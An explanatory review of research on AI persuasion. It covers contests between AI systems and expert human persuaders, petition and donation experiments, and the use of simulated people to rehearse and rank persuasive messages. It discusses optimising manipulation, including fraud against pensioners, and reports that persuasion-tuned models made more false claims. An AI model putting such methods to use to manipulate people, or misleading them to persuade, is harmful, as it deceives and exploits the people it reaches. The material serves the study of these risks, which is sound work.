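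All three writers see a gap between how well AI persuades in the laboratory and in the world, but they explain it differently. Simon and Tadepalli describe a capable persuader that can't get people to listen. Linch counts seizing attention, building relationships and creating movements as part of persuasion, so by that definition an AI system that can't do these things is a mediocre persuader. AI may learn these skills if they are what it lacks, but a crowded and distrustful world may remain an obstacle however clever AI becomes.

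Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders soon. In Linch's assessment, AI is already more persuasive than the typical professional in laboratory settings, but still less persuasive in the real world. Linch now thinks AI is somewhat less likely to surpass the best humans before it fully automates AI research, but still ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about.

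Some persuaders, like the trusted everyday assistant that Barnes described, would already have people's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a future in which AI systems influence someone's allies, constituents and social media at once, and avoiding AI may be impossible. Reaching people would then be no obstacle. It is also much less of an obstacle for a persuader with only one target, such as a fraudster who already has a pensioner's telephone number.

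Rehearsal may do little to help a system get someone's attention. The system could ask a simulated Ruth which envelope she would open, but whether the real Ruth opens it may depend on whether she is late for a bus, which the charity's description of her is unlikely to include.

### When the simulated person is wrong

A persuader that rehearses on simulated people depends on the quality of the simulation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore of Stanford University and three colleagues argue that if a simulated target doesn't change its mind as a human would, studying it will reveal only artefacts of the simulator. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In their tests, an ordinary language model playing a person changed its view more when the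 persuader merely restated its claim than when the persuader argued properly.

Suppose an appeal to Ruth begins by thanking her for deciding to give again. The simulated Ruth may donate because a donation fits that opening, while the real Ruth, who has decided nothing, is annoyed. This flaw in the simulator might never matter when testing twenty ordinary drafts, but with a hundred thousand, the top-scoring draft will probably be one that benefits from it. This is called overoptimisation, which means searching so hard for a high score on an imperfect measure that the winner scores well because of the measure's errors.

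The earlier formula for the gain from choosing the best of n messages leaves out this danger because it assumes the simulator is about equally reliable for every message. But a simulator is likely to be least reliable for strange messages unlike any people have reacted to before, and a very large search produces more of these. If the search is large enough, the top-scoring message could do worse than a draft picked at random. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, because a high score would be the weakest evidence for the most unfamiliar messages.

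Some evidence also suggests that AI can persuade people without understanding them very well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance against a rational bot when it had to work out what the bot knew and wanted, but it persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did.

A persuader can guard against the simulator's mistakes by checking its results on real people. It could use simulation to cut a thousand drafts to five, then test each on a few hundred people. That would expose an appeal that fails badly outside the simulator. Finding the best of several decent appeals is much harder. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two appeals takes roughly 6,000 people for each. A company with millions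 of users could run such tests all the time, but a small group of fraudsters couldn't. Large tests on real people also give up much of the low cost and privacy that made rehearsal attractive.

Simulators will also improve. Moore and his colleagues built one that explicitly tracks the target's beliefs, and they acknowledge that a more faithful simulated target could help someone optimise manipulation as well as study it. Researchers are trying to fix the faults of today's simulators, so those faults are not a lasting reason for reassurance.

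### Rehearsal as a useful tool

Rehearsal also has many harmless uses, and some people expect these to matter most. For example, Liu, Yen and colleagues built their audience simulator to help people communicate better in everyday situations. A hospital could test a leaflet on simulated patients to find out where they get confused. They wouldn't have to be very lifelike to reveal that the leaflet leaves out how many tablets to take. Simon suggests that public bodies could use persuasive AI to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them stop smoking.

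People can also practise against a simulated opponent. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the study with champion debaters, describes a coaching tool that let the experts practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The AI still won after the coaching. The coached experts matched the AI only when the researchers also restricted it to human speed and message length, so coaching alone can't explain the tie.

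The same arrangement could train people to resist manipulation. An AI system could play a caller from a fake bank while a pensioner practises asking awkward questions and hanging up. Tomaino's results suggest that people might benefit from practising arguing back at a chatbot, since they tend not to do it. Researchers could also use rehearsal to discover manipulative techniques before criminals do, then train people or software to recognise them. But a list of techniques that work is just as useful to a criminal, who could start using it long before most people had been trained.

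Not all of these benefits are evidence that rehearsal is safe. If testing messages on simulated smokers makes a health campaign much more persuasive, the same method should work for a tobacco company. The claim that rehearsal is useful but adds little to manipulation is most plausible when it is used for clearer explanations or for practice, where the person being helped wants the help.

### Where the two sides part

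The disagreement comes down to five questions on which evidence can bear:

1. **How persuasive are AI systems now, and why?** If they succeed mainly by supplying a lot of relevant facts quickly, they may have little need to simulate anyone.
2. **Do simulated people react as real people do?** A simulator is of little use to a persuader if it gives way to arguments no human would accept.
3. **Does choosing messages by simulation persuade real people better?** The test is whether the winning message moves real people more than one chosen without simulation.
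4. **Does a model of the individual target help?** The appeal that works best on donors in general may work nearly as well on Ruth as one written specially for her.
5. **Does persuasion in experiments become manipulation in the world?** Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a message, hear from the other side, or forget the whole thing by the following week.

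## How persuasive AI systems are now, and why

In short typed conversations, current AI systems change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of studies with over 80,000 participants. Overlapping teams ran the largest of these studies and recruited mostly British adults through one survey website, Prolific. If Prolific's paid participants are more attentive to a chatbot than other people would be, most of the results share that weakness. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

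### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, a contest between AI and human experts. It included four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, 4,055 people discussed British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes per conversation. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all with the same general instruction to persuade by providing information.

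The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them incentives to do well. They began with 132 ordinary people from Prolific. They also ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies everyone would argue about and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. For each conversation, debaters and tournament winners earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The debaters averaged about £8.50. The best persuaders also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

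| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average, and the debaters moved them roughly two thirds as far. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

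There is little sign that the human average hides a few exceptional persuaders. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, against 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. The statistical method behind that estimate pulls each persuader's result towards the group average, which might conceal a real outlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed this adjustment, three of 318 estimates beat AI by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

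The format suited the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people in person and debaters give speeches to judges, but here they had to type to strangers. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, although the ban on pasting was needed to stop them from using AI themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might friends and doctors whom the target already trusts. The results therefore show AI's lead only in typed conversation between strangers. Plenty of fundraising, campaigning and fraud happens that way, but the format leaves out much of what makes people persuasive.

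### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second attempt after two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over the debaters went from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 6.0 is larger than the figure in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment.)

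Slowing the AI down made much more difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. For some conversations the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater would and aim for an average of 51 words. Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target for the rest of the experiment:

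target = (E − pM) / (1 − p),

where E is the average they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already completed. A model that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a target of 41, which would bring its final average to 51.

Under these limits the AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points. The limits lowered the AI's result by 4.2 points. Its conversations had as many turns as before, so its earlier lead was not simply due to longer conversations.

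The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Long, instant replies contain more arguments, and they may also give people less chance to think of objections. That would fit Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI, although nobody had told the participants in this contest that they were.

### Persuading with a pile of facts

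Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans mainly because it makes so many claims. They used an automated system to count checkable claims, whether true or false, a measure called information density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

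People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its ratings for being enjoyable and for making people feel understood fell by about half as much.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This counts against the idea of open vigilance, since people can't reject false claims that they don't recognise as false.

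But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, or 54% more, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were better or something else about the debaters helped, such as sounding more human. The counts also come from comparing groups that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised restriction on length and speed.

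Even if more claims help, it isn't clear why. Each extra claim might add a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one point a particular person finds convincing, or people might take its length as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish these possibilities with their data, and the possibilities have quite different implications for rehearsal.

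In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that AI sounds more certain. In their main experiment, people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which accounted for part of its advantage. But in the contest with experts, AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won, so certainty is unlikely to be the general explanation.

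Claude's lead over the human persuaders in the quiz began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose people's trust in this way. So people become warier of an AI when they know enough to tell when it is wrong, which is harder with an unfamiliar statistic about immigration than with a quiz question. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans.

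### Bigger models, better instructions and less accuracy

AI models trained with more computing power tend to be more persuasive, but the gain is small. In the *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, which involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in its persuasive effect. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading systems of early 2025 would gain a little over three points.

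The later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter just as much. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were thought to be considerably larger. Developers don't publish the details of this training, and OpenAI may not have been trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive.

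These results don't suggest that persuasive ability is growing as quickly as AI's ability to write software or do mathematics. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the mostly newer models in the contest with experts moved them by about 13. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different issues and instructions. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in 15 minutes.

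Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers compared eight, including a basic one that just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two methods that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and feelings. This counts against the view that AI persuades by understanding the people it talks to, although the models may simply have been bad at these methods.

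Information density explains much of this pattern. Across the different instructions, each additional claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across all models and conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

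Telling the models to use facts also made them less accurate. The share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings they had tried would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

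The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to remove the falsehoods without making a system much less persuasive. But rewarding only persuasion could produce a system that misleads many people, even though nobody told it to lie.

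### Why earlier reviews found no advantage

Reviews of older experiments reached a different conclusion. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments, which had nearly 54,000 participants in total, and found AI about as persuasive as people overall. Their review covered AI in roles such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so it is weak evidence about modern chatbots.

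*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is harder to dismiss because it covers only language models. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that is close to zero and could be due to chance. The results varied a lot between studies, and one of the seven was the quiz experiment in which Claude was more persuasive than its human rivals.

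The review came out in December 2025, but its search for studies ended that May. Tadepalli attributes the difference from later trials to better models and live conversation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five of those seven used messages from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. The *Levers* experiments provide direct evidence that the format matters. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about nine points.

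Limiting AI to a single short message also prevents it from producing far more material than a person can, as did the restrictions on the AI that only tied with the debaters. The old finding of no difference and the new finding of a large one may therefore both be right, since AI may be about as persuasive as humans at equal length and more persuasive when it can write as much as it likes.

The review can't confirm this. Taken alone, neither the model nor the format made a clear difference to the results. Hölbling and colleagues found conversation much more persuasive than single messages when they analysed model, format and topic together, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for such an analysis. The same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is another good reason not to rely on it.

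### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children instead of opinions. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the task was familiar to its staff. Each participant talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to the control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

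People gave about 7p more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and about 21p more after talking to Claude. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger amounts from those who did. But the stakes were tiny, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just received. Persuading someone to give an extra 21p of it is very different from persuading Ruth to set up a monthly payment after she has lost her job.

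Signing a petition under one's own name is a more public commitment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to do this, in a study of 14,779 British adults that used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The AI did not reveal that it was trying to get people to sign. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and accepted emails from the organisation behind the petition.

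A conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures measure actions, not shifts on an opinion scale. The researchers found the effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the correlation between their effects on opinions and their effects on signing was only 0.05. The second compared eight persuasive strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition but the worst way to get signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to act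 increased signing by 21.2 points. A system that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

The correlation is less conclusive than it looks because it is based on only 15 combinations. By a standard calculation, the true figure could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The evidence about learning is stronger. In both experiments, approaches that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of about 0.86. That feeling had no clear relationship with whether people signed.

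One likely reason is that opinions and actions changed in different people. Further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters need a reason to act now rather than more facts about child poverty.

This weakens the claim that AI persuades simply by providing a lot of information. That explanation fits the experiments on opinions but not the petitions, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the donations. In the donation experiment, Claude did give people facts about what a donation would achieve, but they also rated it above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion and help with planning. They may have rated it highly on everything because they had found it convincing.

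The difference also matters when setting up a rehearsal. A charity that asked a simulated Ruth how strongly she supports its work might choose an appeal full of statistics, but it might choose a different one if it asked whether she would donate today. If the charity wants donations and the system scores her opinions instead, the system could pick the wrong message even with a perfectly accurate simulation.

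### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the contest with experts. In the experiments on opinions, 2,782 people answered the same questions as before, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

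Most of the effect therefore disappears, but it is impressive that any of it survives ten months after a 14-minute online chat. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the lasting effect makes it less likely that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The estimate is uncertain, though, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for the follow-up.

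A persuader who needs an immediate decision may not need the effect to last. A fraudster needs a pensioner to believe a story only until the money has gone, and a campaign can contact voters the day before an election. But one conversation would not be enough to convert people to a cause. The experiments don't establish what would happen if someone talked to the same persuasive AI every week.

### What simulation could still add

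AI's advantage over the experts didn't depend on rehearsal. The researchers gave it a general instruction, and it quickly produced a lot of relevant material without first testing its arguments on simulated participants. People can therefore get a persuasive AI today without simulating anyone, though rehearsal might still make it more persuasive.

How much it would gain depends partly on why large numbers of claims work. If each person is convinced by just one or two of the 37, an AI with a good simulator could find those in advance and leave out the rest. If every claim adds a little, an AI that can write 294 words in a second has less need to choose between them. And if people are impressed by the length of the list, choosing which claims to include would be mostly wasted effort.

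Rehearsal should also be more useful when the persuader has little space. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 made it about four points less persuasive. If tripling the number of claims again had the same effect, the AI would need more than 100 to gain another four points, and few people would read them. A text message or the first few seconds of a phone call has room for only one or two claims, so it matters much more which ones the persuader picks. Researchers could test this directly by restricting an AI to 50 words again but letting it choose each reply by trying several on a simulated target. If it then beat the coached debaters, its advantage could not come from saying more than they did.

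In the petition experiment, the average strategy increased signing by 19.7 points and the best of the eight by 23.7. Using a simulator to choose the best single strategy for everyone would therefore have added at most four points over the average, and probably less, because the top result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. The gain could be larger if different strategies work on different people, or if a simulator found a strategy better than all eight. The *Levers* experiments tested both possibilities by selecting replies with a reward model and by giving the AI information about each participant.

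## Do simulated people react as real people do?

The charity could use a simulated Ruth to estimate how willing she is to give, how much a letter would change her willingness, or which of twenty letters would change it most. A simulator can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Most published tests check only one or two, so a good score may be weak evidence of how useful the simulator would be to a persuader.

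### Four kinds of accuracy

A simulator gives accurate answers if simulated people rate a statement roughly as real people would. It predicts effects accurately if a message changes their ratings by about as much as it changes real people's. It ranks messages accurately if the messages that move simulated people most also move real people most. It is accurate about an individual if the simulated Ruth reacts to a letter as Ruth does.

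Suppose donors rate their willingness to give from 0 to 100, and the charity tries two letters on a group of real donors and on two simulators of that group:

| | No letter | Vaccine letter | Child's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real donors | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Simulator A | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Simulator B | 60 | 68 | 64 |

Simulator A's answers are all within three points of the real ones, but the charity would send the wrong letter if it relied on them. Simulator B's answers are at least 20 points off and show effects twice as large as the real ones, yet they put the right letter first. Best-of-n selection needs only an accurate ranking, because doubling every score or adding 20 to it leaves the same message at the top. The size of the effect matters when the charity decides whether a letter is worth the postage.

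Targeting Ruth herself is harder. If some donors respond to prices and others to stories, the best letter for the average donor may be the wrong one for her. It is also hard to check whether a simulator predicts her reaction correctly. Nobody can observe how much a letter changed her mind, because that would require knowing what she would have thought without it. Researchers have to compare groups of similar people, or check whether a simulated person ends up with the same opinion as the real one.

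### Realistic answers, wrong effects

People who build simulated audiences often check the simulated answers against existing surveys, as EY did in its test of Aaru. Checking the simulated effects of a message requires a randomised experiment on real people, an expense that simulation is supposed to avoid. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

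In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether simulators that give realistic answers also correctly estimate the effects of an intervention. They used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11 about climate change, such as reading a description of the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, participants earned by doing a task.

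Li and Ji gave a language model each participant's profile, including age, education, politics and household appliances, along with the text of any intervention. The model then answered in that person's place. For comparison, they used two regression formulas that predict answers from the same background facts.

On a 100-point scale, the models' answers differed from the real person's by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points. The formulas did only slightly better, at 23.0 and 23.7. But the models misjudged the interventions' average effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the formulas' error of 4.3 to 4.4. An error of nine points is larger than the effect that elite debaters achieved in the contest with AI. The formulas did have an advantage, because Li and Ji fitted them to real participants' answers and at this stage gave the language models none.

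Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects of interventions less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts on people from the control group, as a developer might, and chose the one whose answers came closest to the real ones. This prompt showed the model six similar people from the same country with their real answers. It improved the answers of all three models but worsened the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. This is surprising because, when the model simulated someone who had received an intervention, the examples were people who had also received it, so the prompt contained direct evidence of how such people responded.

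A different prompt had the model work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It improved the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations and cut the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. A developer who judged prompts only by how realistic the answers were would not reliably have chosen this one. Realism also didn't help identify the countries where the estimated effects were accurate. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the estimated effects was only 0.10.

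The models did worst on tree planting. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of trees they earned. Among simulated people the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values. The models seem to predict people's actions partly from their beliefs. That would be a serious fault in a simulated donor, because changes in opinion predicted signatures poorly in the petition experiment.

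Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. Simulated opinions generally shifted in the expected direction, so the models responded to the content of an argument when predicting opinions. Simulated tree planting, a measure of behaviour, showed no consistent pattern.

All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and cheap even when new, and are old by the standards of late 2026. The experiments were all about climate change, although the pattern held in two more climate experiments with 20,785 participants. More importantly for rehearsal, Li and Ji tested whether the simulated effects were the right size, not whether they were in the right order. Simulator B would do badly on their test but still choose the right letter. They suggest that researchers could use simulated effects to screen candidate interventions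 before testing them on people, which is close to what a persuader would do.

### Predicting which message works best

The best evidence that language models can rank messages comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of people, and compared the answers of simulated people who had seen a message with the answers of those who hadn't. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

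*Nature* has since published a revised version, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, even for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data. But GPT-4 systematically exaggerated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts its predictions at around twice the size of the real effects, which makes GPT-4 a lot like Simulator B.

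Like EY's 90% figure for Aaru, a correlation of 0.85 across dozens of very different experiments probably overstates how well GPT-4 would choose between letters to Ruth. If the simulator's typical error stays the same but the letters' real effects vary only a third as much as the effects in those experiments, the correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.47. That cuts the expected gain from choosing the best of the twenty letters by almost half.

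The published version includes a test closer to this situation, covering 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. GPT-4's correlations were lower here, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A persuader could therefore get something like an expert panel's shortlist for very little money. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, so human judgement was still useful.

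Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most harmful ones in an existing set. To prevent this, a developer has to restrict what the model will score as well as what it will write.

Results for average effects are also fairly encouraging in studies of other kinds of experiment. According to *The AI interviewer*, a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, the system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) predicted the results of 276 economics experiments in everyday settings with about 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. These experiments tested what people do, so Li and Ji's poor results on tree planting may not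 apply to all behaviour.

*The AI interviewer* also reports a less encouraging result from Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference a message makes, and an interaction is a case where that difference depends on something else, such as the person's age. A charity that sends everyone the same letter can rely on main effects, but to learn which letter suits older donors it needs the interactions, and GPT-4 failed to reproduce about half of those.

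A persuader might also want to sway a committee. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved groups discussing a decision. One tested whether people judge a proposal more harshly when it comes from an adversary. For the groups, the simulated effect was in the same direction as the real one in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The experiments were also based on well-known biases, which the model's training data probably described.

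It is hard to tell how much these results depend on the model, but the difference between models can be very large. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two models to forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.07 for GPT-3.5's and 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. Poor results from small or old models are therefore weak evidence about what the best current ones can do. The two models forecast results directly rather than playing participants, so a persuader may be able to rank messages without simulating anyone.

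### When the simulated person has to talk back

Rehearsing a conversation requires a simulated target that responds believably over several turns, and the evidence here is much worse. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to promote environmentally friendly behaviour among three groups of about 1,200 each: real Americans, simulated copies with the real participants' traits, and people invented by a program. Members of each group either read a statement or chatted with an AI system for up to five rounds.

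The simulated copies and the invented people changed their stance significantly, but the real people barely changed theirs. The copies came closer to the human results than the invented people did, but still exaggerated the effects. The study is a poor test of whether simulations can rank approaches by persuasiveness, because every approach had almost no effect on the real participants and there was hardly any order to predict. It does show how a message that succeeds in rehearsal could fail with real people.

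*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* looks more closely at how simulated people change their minds during a conversation. It describes PersuasionTrace, a platform on which people discuss a claim with an AI persuader and rate their agreement after each of its messages. Jared Moore's team analysed 255 of these conversations, in which GPT-5 was the persuader. Most studies measure opinions only before and after a conversation, so they can't show whether a simulated person changes its mind at the same points as a real one.

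The test in which simulated targets were swayed by repetition used a deliberately useless persuader, whose every message only stated that the claim was true or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the target moved 7.6 points further on average for this persuader than for GPT-5. In one example, the simulated person began with 3% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5 barely changed that figure, while the useless persuader raised it from 3% to 92%.

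The side the persuader took also affected the simulated people too much. One simulated person became 92 points more favourable to letting felons vote when the persuader argued for it. An argument against felon voting had no effect when the starting opinion was reversed. A charity or campaign using such a simulator could end up choosing messages because they matched the model's own leanings.

These faults changed the ranking of persuaders. Moore's team compared the useless persuader with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The useless persuader came second of the six against the ordinary simulator and first against a version whose instructions described how the person's beliefs were connected. The human participants had talked only to GPT-5, so the study didn't directly test how people react to the useless persuader. But everyday experience of arguing with people who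 just repeat themselves gives reason to doubt that it deserves first place.

### Giving the simulated person beliefs to update

Moore's team built a simulator that avoids this problem by keeping track of the target's beliefs outside the language model. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of connected beliefs with probabilities attached. For the claim "Social media are making people stupid", one supporting belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention spans. The network records how likely the person is to accept the claim if they hold this belief, and how likely if they don't. After every message from the persuader, the simulator goes through three steps:

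1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each one, it judges which belief the argument concerns, how relevant it is, how well it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. The program turns each argument into a push on that belief. The push has a force *f*, which is larger if the argument is relevant and uses a style that works on this simulated person. It also has a direction *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the argument's support for the persuader's side, from 0 to 1. If *u* is positive, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu*. If *u* is negative, it divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*|. It then recalculates the connected beliefs.
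3. A language model writes the person's reply, using the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos reduce attention spans, and the persuader cites a relevant study with *f* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.9. Then *u* is 0.8 and the program multiplies the odds by 1.32, which raises the belief to about 47%. If the person has a 70% chance of accepting the main claim when they hold the supporting belief and a 30% chance when they don't, their agreement with the claim rises from 46% to 49%. Simply repeating the claim changes almost nothing, because a repetition contains hardly any logic, emotion or authority and should get a very small *f*.

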